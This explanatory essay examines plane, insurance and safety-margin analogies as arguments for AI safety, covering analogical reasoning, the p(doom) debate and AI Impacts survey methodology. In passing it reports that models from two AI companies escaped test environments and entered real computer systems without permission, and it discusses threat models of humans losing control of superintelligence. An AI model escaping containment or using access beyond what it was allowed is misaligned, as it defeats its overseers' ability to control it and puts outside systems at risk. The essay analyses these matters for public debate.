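# Planes, insurance and safety margins: everyday prudence as an argument for AI safety

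## What the comparisons say and how an argument from analogy works

Advocates of AI safety often appeal to everyday prudence. Most of us would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Homeowners buy fire insurance, although few of them will ever have a serious fire. Engineers design bridges to carry much more than the heaviest traffic they expect. In each case, sensible people go to some trouble to guard against a disaster that will probably not happen, and advocates conclude that governments and companies should do the same with AI.

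People can follow the comparisons without technical knowledge, which is much of their appeal. A newspaper opinion article brought the plane comparison to a wide audience in 2023, and it is still used. On 30 November 2026 the pseudonymous commentator BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, paired the question with a Nobel laureate's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Critics object that AI has no crash record from which to calculate such a number, and that giving up a technology means losing far more than giving up a flight.

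### The basic terms

In an AI catastrophe, AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A cyberattack that closed a country's hospitals for a week would be a disaster but not a catastrophe in this sense, because people could recover from it.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of extinction alone, while others include outcomes that some humans survive, so two people's figures may not describe the same event. Shendruk's example is Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk objects that the number isn't based on data. That is a fair description, because Hubinger's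 figure is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief stated as a probability, whereas an airline's accident rate is a frequency, meaning how often something has happened in a long record of similar cases. Much of the dispute over the plane comparison is about whether a credence can serve the same purpose as a frequency.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, or one chance in a thousand, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is a thousandth of the world's population. The figure is an average, not a forecast that eight million particular people will be rescued. In 999 cases out of a thousand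 the mathematicians' work would make no difference to whether humanity survived, and in the remaining case it would save everyone. The figure also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make it much larger.

Risk aversion is a preference for a guaranteed amount over a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse person would rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Risk aversion can make it sensible for a household to pay an insurer more than its expected loss from fire. An appeal to insurance therefore relies on risk aversion, which Gowers's calculation does not.

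### The form of the argument

Philosophers have a standard pattern for arguments of this kind. Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets it out as follows: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The source case here is the plane, the insured house or the bridge, and the target case is AI. Filled in, the argument runs:

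1. In the source case, a modest probability of disaster is a good reason for caution.
2. AI has the features that make it a good reason there.
3. So a modest probability of an AI catastrophe is a good reason for caution about AI.

The argument draws a conclusion about what people ought to do, unlike the analogies scientists use to make predictions. Waller (2001), in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, explains the difference with two imaginary friends. Alice, a vegetarian, guesses that Barbara is one too because they support the same political causes. If Barbara turns out to eat meat, Alice is only surprised. But suppose Barbara agrees that it would be wrong for stronger and smarter aliens to eat humans, and Alice replies that the same principle protects animals. Barbara then has to answer the argument or contradict herself.

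Waller calls the second type deductive and describes it in four steps: we agree about one case, some principle most plausibly explains our agreement, that principle also covers a new case, and so consistency requires us to judge the new case the same way.

The plane comparison belongs to this type. It only concerns what to do once somebody has accepted the one-in-ten figure, which comes from surveys or individual researchers. The comparison contains no evidence that AI is dangerous. A reader whose own p(doom) is one in a billion can consistently refuse to board the plane and carry on building AI.

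Waller allows two replies to such an argument, rejecting the principle or denying that it covers the new case. Both require stating the principle, which is harder than it looks for the plane comparison. "Never accept a one-in-ten chance of death" is too broad, since a patient with a fatal illness may sensibly accept surgery at those odds. "Never accept a one-in-ten chance of death for something you could easily do without" fits both the patient and the passenger. Whether this principle covers AI depends on how easily humanity could do without AI, which the plane comparison doesn't settle.

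The philosopher Trudy Govier thinks we can often judge arguments from analogy by comparing the cases directly, without formulating a principle. Waller replies that this works only until two people disagree about whether some difference matters, as people in the AI debate already do.

### Testing an analogy

Counting similarities does not work as a test of an analogy, because a real similarity can have nothing to do with the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to be found in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments are too.

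Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern discussion, proposed three conditions for analogies in science. First, the source and the target must share observable properties. Second, in the source, those properties must be causally related to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. Third, the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, and Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

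Bartha finds these conditions too strict. Requiring observable likeness would rule out analogies in mathematics, and which differences count as essential depends on what the analogy is for. Bartha keeps two requirements. The shared features must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the source case, and the target case, here AI, must not have a critical difference that breaks that connection.

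So it is no objection to the plane comparison that AI has no wings. A serious objection has to find something that makes caution reasonable in the familiar case and is absent from AI. Each of the three comparisons has at least one candidate:

| Source case | Why caution is reasonable there | A difference that might cancel it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the flight | The passenger may well die on board, and staying at home is safe and cheap | Giving up AI may cost a great deal, and others may build it anyway |
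| Fire insurance | The premium is small beside the loss, and the insurer pays if the house burns | No insurer could compensate anyone after extinction |
| Safety margin | Engineers can measure loads and the strength of materials | AI developers have no agreed measure of either |

Some writers name the feature their comparison depends on, which makes it easier to test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, explains that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear engineering require extensive testing because failures there are severe and irreversible. It criticizes AI developers for instead keeping the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually just a nuisance. A critic could refute this comparison by showing that AI failures are mild or reversible.

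*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis that breaks the views of public figures down into premises, finds that the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun disagree partly about which analogy fits AI safety. Yampolskiy rejects the comparison with cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes, because an existential disaster allows no second chance. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with engineers improving the guardrails as they go. In Bartha's terms, Yampolskiy is pointing to a critical difference, but if LeCun is right about the pace and the warning signs, developers would seldom face a mistake they couldn't recover from.

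Whether an analogy is good enough also depends on how much it has to prove. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument acceptable because Reid claimed so little. John Stuart Mill dismissed it because we knew too little about the planets. Similarly, a listener may reasonably accept the comparison between AI and a plane as an argument for a research budget but reject it as an argument for a ban.

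### Counterexamples, models and three conclusions

People use the comparisons in two ways, and the difference between them accounts for a good deal of talking past each other.

Sometimes the comparison is a counterexample. When someone says there is no need to worry about an AI catastrophe because it probably won't happen, the reply is that the plane probably won't crash either, and you still wouldn't board it. Govier's *Logical Analogies* (1985) studies this technique of refuting an argument by building a parallel one that is plainly bad. In one of its examples, the writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin, since nearly all heroin addicts had begun with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger answered that nearly all of them had begun by drinking water. This refutes the inference, but it does not show that marijuana is harmless. In the same way, the plane comparison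 refutes the idea that people may ignore any unlikely disaster, but it does not establish what anyone should do about AI. Nor does it answer a sceptic who considers the probability negligible or the proposed remedy too expensive, because neither objection relies on that idea.

At other times people treat the comparison as a model and try to work out from it what to do and how much of it. The scientist Michael Nielsen, quoted by nescio13 (2026) in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, uses fire safety to suggest where to spend. He observes that societies dealt with fire by adopting fire codes, which are expensive and unpopular, and by changing buildings, materials and institutions, rather than by making matches safe. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price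 hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists safety buffers and redundant defences among the tools that AI developers could adopt from fields such as nuclear safety.

An analogy must fit much more closely when it is used as a model than when it is used as a counterexample. One example of an unlikely disaster worth avoiding refutes the claim that no unlikely disaster is worth avoiding. But if household insurance is used to decide how much to spend on AI safety, the two cases must be alike in the size of the loss, the odds and what the money buys.

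The conclusions also differ in strength. The mildest is that people should pay attention to the risk. This requires little more than very high stakes and a probability that nobody can show to be negligible, because thinking about the risk takes few resources. Gowers holds roughly this position. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried to be and wanted more people to think about the question.

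A stronger conclusion, that people should spend money, holds only if the spending reduces the risk by enough to justify its price. Gowers gets his figure of eight million expected lives saved by assuming that mathematicians can cut the risk by one chance in a thousand, which he does not try to show.

The strongest conclusion is that people should refuse to proceed. For AI this would mean a temporary or open-ended pause in developing the most capable systems. Defenders of a pause have to show that it would lower the danger and that the safety gained would be worth more than what everyone gave up in the meantime.

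The plane comparison leads straight to refusal, since a passenger at the gate can do little except decline to board. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Wiggins (2026) offers a source case that is closer to AI. A new kind of nuclear power would give the whole world cheap and abundant energy, but with a 10% chance of killing all human life over the next 50 years. Wiggins thinks most of us would hold off. Because the benefit is now large and shared, and the danger falls on everybody, two of the obvious objections to the plane comparison no longer apply. The 10% is still stipulated, and Wiggins deliberately leaves aside whether the real estimates for AI are reasonable.

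### The same arguments about climate change

People used both the insurance and the plane comparisons in the debate over global warming before applying them to AI. In *Buying greenhouse insurance*, Manne and Richels (1992) turned the idea of insurance into a formal model. They built Global 2100, a computer model of the world's energy system, to estimate what limits on carbon dioxide would cost. They concluded that cutting emissions was not the only possible response, and looked for the least-cost mix of lower emissions, new technology and research to settle the scientific uncertainties.

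Comparing emission cuts to an insurance premium raises the question of their cost. *The cost of greenhouse insurance*, a 1992 article on the same model in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute, put the eventual cost of the targets discussed at that year's Earth Summit at several percent of annual GDP for developed countries. Even then, the targets would not have stabilised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Allowing more time for new technology to arrive would have made the cuts much cheaper. The insurance comparison therefore supported both people who wanted to act and people who wanted to act slowly.

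It is also hard to say what a fair premium would be. An article on the World Economic Forum's site, *Would we benefit from climate insurance?* (2015), points out that no market data show how much people would pay to make civilization-threatening events less likely, so any allowance for risk aversion rests on somewhat arbitrary assumptions. It argues for making the allowance anyway, because the insurance benefits of climate policy could be as large as all its other benefits combined. In Northwestern University's *Earth Day 2026* (2026), the economist Charles Manski still recommends the comparison with insurance, because there would be no market for insurance if people could predict the future with certainty.

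In 2017, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan compared a 5% probability of extreme warming to a one-in-twenty chance that the plane you are about to board will crash, as Monroe reported in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*. The outcomes differ, however. The 5% figure was for warming that would do catastrophic damage or worse by 2050, a category that began at 3°C. Ramanathan and his co-author Yangyang Xu spoke of possible threats to human survival only above 5°C.

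Ramanathan also had a second version, which Murdock reported for the University of California. He asked how many of us would buckle our grandchildren into a seat on such a plane, and said that with climate change "we have already put them in that plane." The passengers in this version never chose to fly, and nobody can refuse to board because the plane has already taken off. Ramanathan's remedies were meant to reduce a danger already under way by cutting carbon dioxide, soot and methane and taking carbon back out of the atmosphere. With AI, someone who believes that the dangerous systems do not exist yet can still use the first version to argue against building them. Someone who believes that nobody can now stop their development can use only the second, which supports making that development safer.

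## The plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing

### From a talk to the New York Times

Shortly before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. He then asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it told them there was a 10% chance that "everybody goes down", and added, "We are rapidly onboarding people onto this plane."

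The rest of the talk was about companies releasing language models faster than society could adapt, as the speakers thought had happened with social media. Raskin called the scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than people, improves itself and kills everyone a "significant and real concern", but said it was not what they had come to discuss. Boarding the plane therefore stood for adopting the new chatbots, although the 10% figure was about losing control of AI.

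The comparison reached a much larger audience on 24 March. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) opened *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a guest essay for the New York Times, with the plane and described technology companies as "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane". They described the survey's outcome more fully, as human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They pointed out that drug companies cannot sell a medicine until it passes safety checks, and asked world leaders to "buy time". Mollman (2023), in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*, noted the same day that they offered no specific ideas for regulation.

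In an interview that month, the NBC presenter Lester Holt asked Raskin what he himself thought of the researchers' odds. According to *Video Link*, a transcript of the interview, Raskin said "I don't know!" and then put the plane question again, to which Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!" Raskin's uncertainty is consistent with his use of the comparison. A passenger doesn't need an opinion about metal fatigue to be put off by what the engineers say, and the comparison asks people who have no p(doom) of their own to rely on experts in the same way.

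### Boeing's head of safety

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his estimate of more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Five days after the resignation, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

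Within days, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* used the plane comparison again. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. On 22 September, a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, *I don’t want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), returned to the simpler version, a ticket for a plane with a "10%-plus chance" of crashing.

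Axios changed the analogy in two ways. The warning now comes from one named person responsible for safety, rather than half of a large group as in 2023, and it concerns the next generation of aircraft. A passenger who hears it has no reason to leave their current plane, but has good reason to ask why Boeing is still building the next one. The second change brings the analogy closer to Hubinger's view. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considers the risks from current AI low.

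### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument is short:

1. The people who built the plane say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board.
2. A sensible passenger who heard this would not board.
3. AI developers are putting everyone on a plane like this.
4. So AI developers should stop or slow down.

Few people dispute the passenger's decision not to fly, and the argument's difficulties are in its other steps. It makes little difference that only half the engineers gave the warning. If the other half put the chance of a crash at zero, the average would still be one in twenty, and few people would fly at those odds either.

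#### Are they really the engineers?

We listen to an aircraft engineer's warning because engineers have tested the plane and gain nothing by calling it unsafe. Critics doubt that AI researchers have similar test evidence or that they have nothing to gain from their warnings.

They have a point about the testing. paddo, who thinks the agreement of Coxon's colleagues is the real news, still calls Hubinger's 10% "a belief, not a measurement". Axios explains that people inside an AI company can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and not on alignment. In aviation terms, he built engines, while Hubinger is closer to the safety department.

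Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, since most of their predictions have been wrong. If Ball is right, the passenger should ignore both the engineers who give a 10% chance of a crash and those who say the plane is fine. That leaves the passenger with no estimate from the people who know the plane best, which is different from having a low estimate from them.

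No airline would advertise its planes as deadly, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. The timing added to their suspicion, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon answered that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the charge against Coxon but not against colleagues who agreed with him and stayed, although saying publicly that their employer has no plan for its most dangerous product would be unlikely to help it sell shares.

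In 2023, Harris and Raskin had to rely on a survey of researchers, not a warning from the people building a particular system. That weakness has largely gone. In July 2026, according to another article in Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing it did not commit anyone to a figure of 10%, but it does show that worry about the speed of development is common among the people building AI.

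#### What counts as boarding?

The 10% figure fits the analogy only if boarding the plane means being alive when somebody builds a superintelligence. In that sense everyone is on board, including people who have never touched a computer. The figure doesn't describe the risk of using a chatbot, which anyone can decline to do and which nobody in the debate thinks will kill one user in ten.

It also affects the remedy. Harari and colleagues mostly objected to companies pushing products into daily life too quickly. A slower launch gives schools, courts and newspapers time to adjust, but it does much less about a system that could cause a catastrophe before it goes on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their models had escaped from a test environment and got into real computer systems without permission. This happened during the companies' own tests,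 so customers could not have prevented it by refusing the product.

#### From refusing to board to grounding the plane

The argument moves from a passenger's decision about their own life to a conclusion about what developers may do with other people's lives. It therefore needs the further premise that nobody should expose others to a danger they would sensibly refuse. Most of us would readily hold an airline to that rule, though people also accept many smaller risks that others create for them.

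Delaying a flight makes it safer only if mechanics use the time to work on the plane. People who accept the warning about AI disagree about whether a delay should mean stopping development or slowing it down. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be warranted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but had written the day before that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to paddo, the two men agree only on the diagnosis. The plane comparison doesn't settle their disagreement, because a passenger at the gate has no say in the maintenance schedule.

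### The pilot, the destination and the people who stay behind

In aviation, one company builds the plane, another flies it, and a public authority can ground it, but a leading AI company designs and tests its own system and largely decides when to release it. This was part of Coxon's complaint when he wrote that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat.

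Passengers usually take some comfort in knowing that the pilot would die in the same crash. AI executives would also die if AI killed everyone, yet they keep developing it. According to Coxon, Anthropic's leaders understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to do it themselves. Stanciuc calls this a trap, because a company that stops hands the lead to whoever worries least. If so, the pilot's willingness to fly isn't evidence that the plane is safe, because the pilot expects a plane to leave anyway and would rather fly it than leave it to somebody careless.

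The plane may also have no pilot in control, as if the crew could not switch off the autopilot. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board that September, expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they build one without more robust alignment.

The question "Would you board?" leaves out where the plane is going, so listeners naturally picture a trip that can wait, such as a holiday or a business meeting. Harari and colleagues do name a destination. They write that AI could help defeat cancer, discover lifesaving drugs and deal with the climate and energy crises, but that the height of this "skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. That is true if it does collapse, but on the figure they use, there is up to a 90% chance that it won't, and someone with an incurable cancer has more at stake in the trip than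 a tourist does. The plane analogy doesn't help us judge how much risk the benefits can justify, because that depends as much on medicine as on aviation.

A passenger who refuses to board a plane survives if it crashes, but if AI kills everyone, it also kills the people who refused to use it and the citizens of countries that banned it. Refusal protects people only if it stops AI development. They would then go on living with the diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

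### One flight or ten years of flights

A 10% crash risk normally applies to a single flight of a few hours, whereas Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, which BrooklynDad_Defiant! compared with the plane, is 10% to 20% and, according to the writer Andrew Doyle, covers thirty years.

If the danger is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because someone who faces that risk ten times has a 90% chance of surviving. Hinton's range over thirty years is 0.35% to 0.74% a year. So Hubinger's estimate is more alarming, even though Hinton's upper figure is twice as large. Over thirty years, Hubinger's annual rate would give a total risk of 27%.

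The danger is probably not the same every year, however. Hubinger thinks it is low now and expects it to come from later systems. If most of it arrives with the first superintelligence, the plane comparison fits well, because there is something like a single takeoff that people can refuse beforehand. If each more capable model adds a little risk, a better comparison is ten flights, each with about a 1% chance of crashing. The total risk is almost the same, at 9.6%, but it is much harder to say when to stop, because no single flight stands out as the one to refuse and after nine safe landings the airline will point to its record.

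Another mismatch makes the comparison, if anything, too mild. The passenger's 10% is the chance of a crash if the plane takes off, while Hubinger's is the chance of extinction by about 2036, whether or not anyone has built a superintelligence by then. If someone thinks there is only a 50% chance that developers will build one in that time, and that all the danger comes from it, an overall risk of 10% means a 20% risk if it is built.

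Maxwell's summary, by contrast, adds the condition "without proper safeguards" to the 10%. Hubinger's post contains no such condition. The figure would then describe a plane that had missed its maintenance, and we could infer little from it about a well-maintained one.

### The objection that no plane exists

Another objection to the 2023 version is that the plane did not exist. Nobody had built or even designed the kind of AI that could cause extinction, so asking researchers how likely it was to crash was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets.

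This is a good objection to the step about the engineers. The Wright brothers knew as much about powered flight as anyone alive, but they could have learned almost nothing from that knowledge about jet engines or air traffic control. If AI researchers were in the same position in 2023, their 10% was a guess about a machine that someone else might one day design.

The usual reply is that not knowing the design shouldn't reassure anyone. A passenger who asks about the crash risk won't feel better on hearing that nobody can estimate it because nobody has worked out how the plane will fly. Harris made a similar point to Holt about the AI systems of 2023, saying that "we literally don't know how it works" and that companies were releasing them before they knew whether they were safe. Without knowing the design, nobody has grounds for putting the risk at either 10% or one in a million.

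But the reply is weaker than it seems, because it only gives a reason not to board a plane that hasn't been designed, which nobody can do anyway. The possibility that a jumbo jet might crash decades later gave the Wright brothers no reason to give up in 1903. By the time jumbo jets arrived, engineers had learned from many smaller accidents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise compares today's AI to the airplanes of 1910, which in hindsight "look incredibly dangerous" and were really only for daredevils. He expects AI to transform ordinary life over many decades, with humans still in the loop. On this view, people will make AI safe as they made flying safe, by using it and correcting what goes wrong. This is a reasonable hope as long as the accidents stay small enough to learn from. An AI catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas the daredevils of 1910 risked mainly their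 own lives.

The comparison with the Wright brothers fits less well than it did in 2023. Axios describes leaps within a single year in AI systems' ability to act on their own and to attack computers, and in how much they speed up AI research itself. The companies that expect to build superintelligence are training one model after another and can study each before starting on the next. That puts them in a much better position than the Wright brothers were, and makes them more like Boeing engineers discussing their next aircraft. The objection still holds in that the dangerous aircraft hasn't been built yet. Coxon writes that these "will soon be superhuman systems", which concedes that they aren't yet. In 2023 the missing blueprint was a reason to discount the warning, but part of Hubinger's warning is that construction is going ahead without a blueprint for safety.

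Some sceptics deny that AI this dangerous is coming. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that agents powered by language models cannot become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven. Such an agent is an ordinary program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. Newport considers most of these agents harmless, and cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records from coding agents that found no high-severity incidents.

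Newport makes an exception for agents that have hacking tools, no guardrails and few checks on their actions, and that run for days without supervision. He believes the break-outs of summer 2026 involved such agents, and he wants companies to stop building more powerful ones. He thinks stopping would cost them almost no revenue. So he supports a halt for one narrow class of system without accepting the 10%, and the harm he has in mind is serious but not catastrophic.

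Newport's confidence about superintelligence rests on limits that changed a lot in the year before he wrote. If he is wrong about those limits, the agents he wants to stop are, on his own reading, the ones Hubinger was talking about. Someone who can't decide whether Newport or Hubinger is right about extinction can still agree with Newport that those agents should be stopped.

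## What AI researchers were asked and what they answered

The "half the engineers" in the 2023 plane comparison were respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, studies how AI is likely to develop. In the summer of 2022, it wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17%.

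Most respondents saw only some of the questions. To keep the survey short, and to find out whether small changes of wording affected the answers, AI Impacts gave different questions to randomly chosen groups. Three of the questions concerned the worst outcomes:

| What respondents put a probability on | Number who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fail to control advanced AI, and this causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 162 | 10% |
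| Future advances in AI cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, by whatever route | 149 | 5% |
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, so at least half of each group gave that figure or higher. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

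### From the questionnaire to the op-ed

The 10% comes from the first row. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means half of 162 people, or about 81.

Harris and the op-ed each left out part of the question those people had answered. In the talk, Harris said humans could go extinct because they could not control AI, but didn't mention the loss of power, which some respondents may have thought more likely than extinction. The op-ed included the loss of power but attributed the danger to future AI systems in general, which is the question in the second row, where the median was 5%. The op-ed also said that the survey covered over 700 people and that half of them gave this answer, which suggests that about 350 people did.

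A more careful version of the op-ed's claim would have sounded almost as alarming. On the general question in the third row, 48% of the 559 respondents (about 268 people) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That group is much larger than the one the op-ed relied on, although "extremely bad" is vaguer than the outcome the op-ed described.

The median answer was 5% even though 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If about a dozen of the 559 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. A headline that reports 5% and one that reports 10% can therefore be based on nearly the same answers.

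The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent, however. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet it got the higher median. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. A comment on AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* quotes its remark that the higher figure was "weirdly more" than the one for AI in general.

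Chance could explain the difference in 2022, since both groups were small. It is a less convincing explanation now, because in 2023, when many more people answered the question about control, the results were again 10% for that question and 5% for the broader one. Wording probably matters, since the question about control suggests how the disaster would happen, and that makes the disaster easier to believe in.

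### A response rate of 4%?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and another critic, Sundin, objected to the op-ed's use of the survey. They said that only 4% of the researchers had responded, and that the respondents had selected themselves and had not built the systems they were asked about.

The 4% comes from dividing the 162 people who answered the question about control by the 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted. But most of those who replied never saw that question. Katja Grace, who has led the surveys since 2016, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from about October 2025. She argues that the smaller group is an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey, because AI Impacts chose at random who would see each question. In 2023, people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

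Grace is right about this, and the 2022 response rate was 17%. The result is still less precise because the sample was small. With 162 people, chance could easily move the share who say 10% or more by eight percentage points in either direction, so "half" could have been anything from 42% to 58%. That difference is too small to change anyone's decision about boarding a plane.

### Who chose to reply

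Self-selection is a more serious objection, because randomly assigning questions can't correct for who agrees to take part. If worried researchers are more likely to fill in a survey about AI, the median will be too high however AI Impacts assigns the questions.

Grace's defence starts with what researchers had been told when they decided whether to take part. The introduction to the 2022 questionnaire described a study of "progress in artificial intelligence" and did not mention extinction, and the 2023 invitation used the phrase "the future of AI progress". In 2023, AI Impacts also sent many reminders and paid respondents, typically $50 each, to give people without strong opinions a reason to take part.

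Some people could still have quit on reaching a subject they disliked, but in 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question got to the end. Grace also works out the worst case, in which the 5% who quit were the least worried of all. The true median would then be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the current median.

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", the answer one would expect from people who work on AI safety. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise the alarm about it.

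This shows that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5%, but sceptics may still have been less likely than others to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Other differences in who replied may have skewed the results in different directions. In 2023, women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher figures for extinction or loss of power than others.

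The results could depend heavily on the researchers who ignored the 2022 invitation. As a rough calculation, suppose all of them would have put the danger from losing control of AI at zero. About one in twelve of those contacted would still have given a figure of at least 10%, and the average across everyone contacted would be at least 0.85%, or about one in 120. That is far below one in ten, and the assumption is unrealistically pessimistic about the survey, but an airline could not sell tickets for flights with a one in 120 chance of crashing.

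The answers of people who had hardly thought about the subject rule out one kind of bias in the survey, but they are also a problem for the plane comparison. We listen to the engineers because they have examined the plane. If researchers who can't remember considering the question give the same median as everybody else, the figure doesn't seem to come from anything they learned by studying the question. Grace does report that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so thinking more about the issue doesn't seem to make researchers less worried.

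### Authors of papers and builders of systems

The objection that the respondents hadn't built the systems is correct. The op-ed described them as researchers behind the leading companies, but AI Impacts contacted people because they had published at two conferences. Some of them did work for AI companies. However, a researcher can publish at NeurIPS on sorting photographs without ever having worked on a large language model.

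In 2023 Grace compared respondents in industry with those in universities and found a median of at least 5% in both groups. The comparison helps only a little, because "industry" includes many firms that aren't trying to build superintelligence.

Better evidence has since come from people much closer to being the engineers who built the plane. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter to the US government, AI company employees say there is a "real risk" that AI development speeds up until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. But the letter has no response rate, so we don't know how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. "Real risk" could also mean 1% to one signatory and 50% to another.

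### What Grace concedes

Grace does not regard the answers as reliable forecasts. She writes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the same question is worded differently, and that their answers vary so widely that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, is the full account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In 2023 they asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. The dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

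The form of the answer also affected the results. For the question about tasks, the result was 17 years away among respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 years away among those who gave probabilities for particular years. Compared with that gap, the difference between 5% and 10% on the extinction questions is small, and it would be a mistake to build an argument on it.

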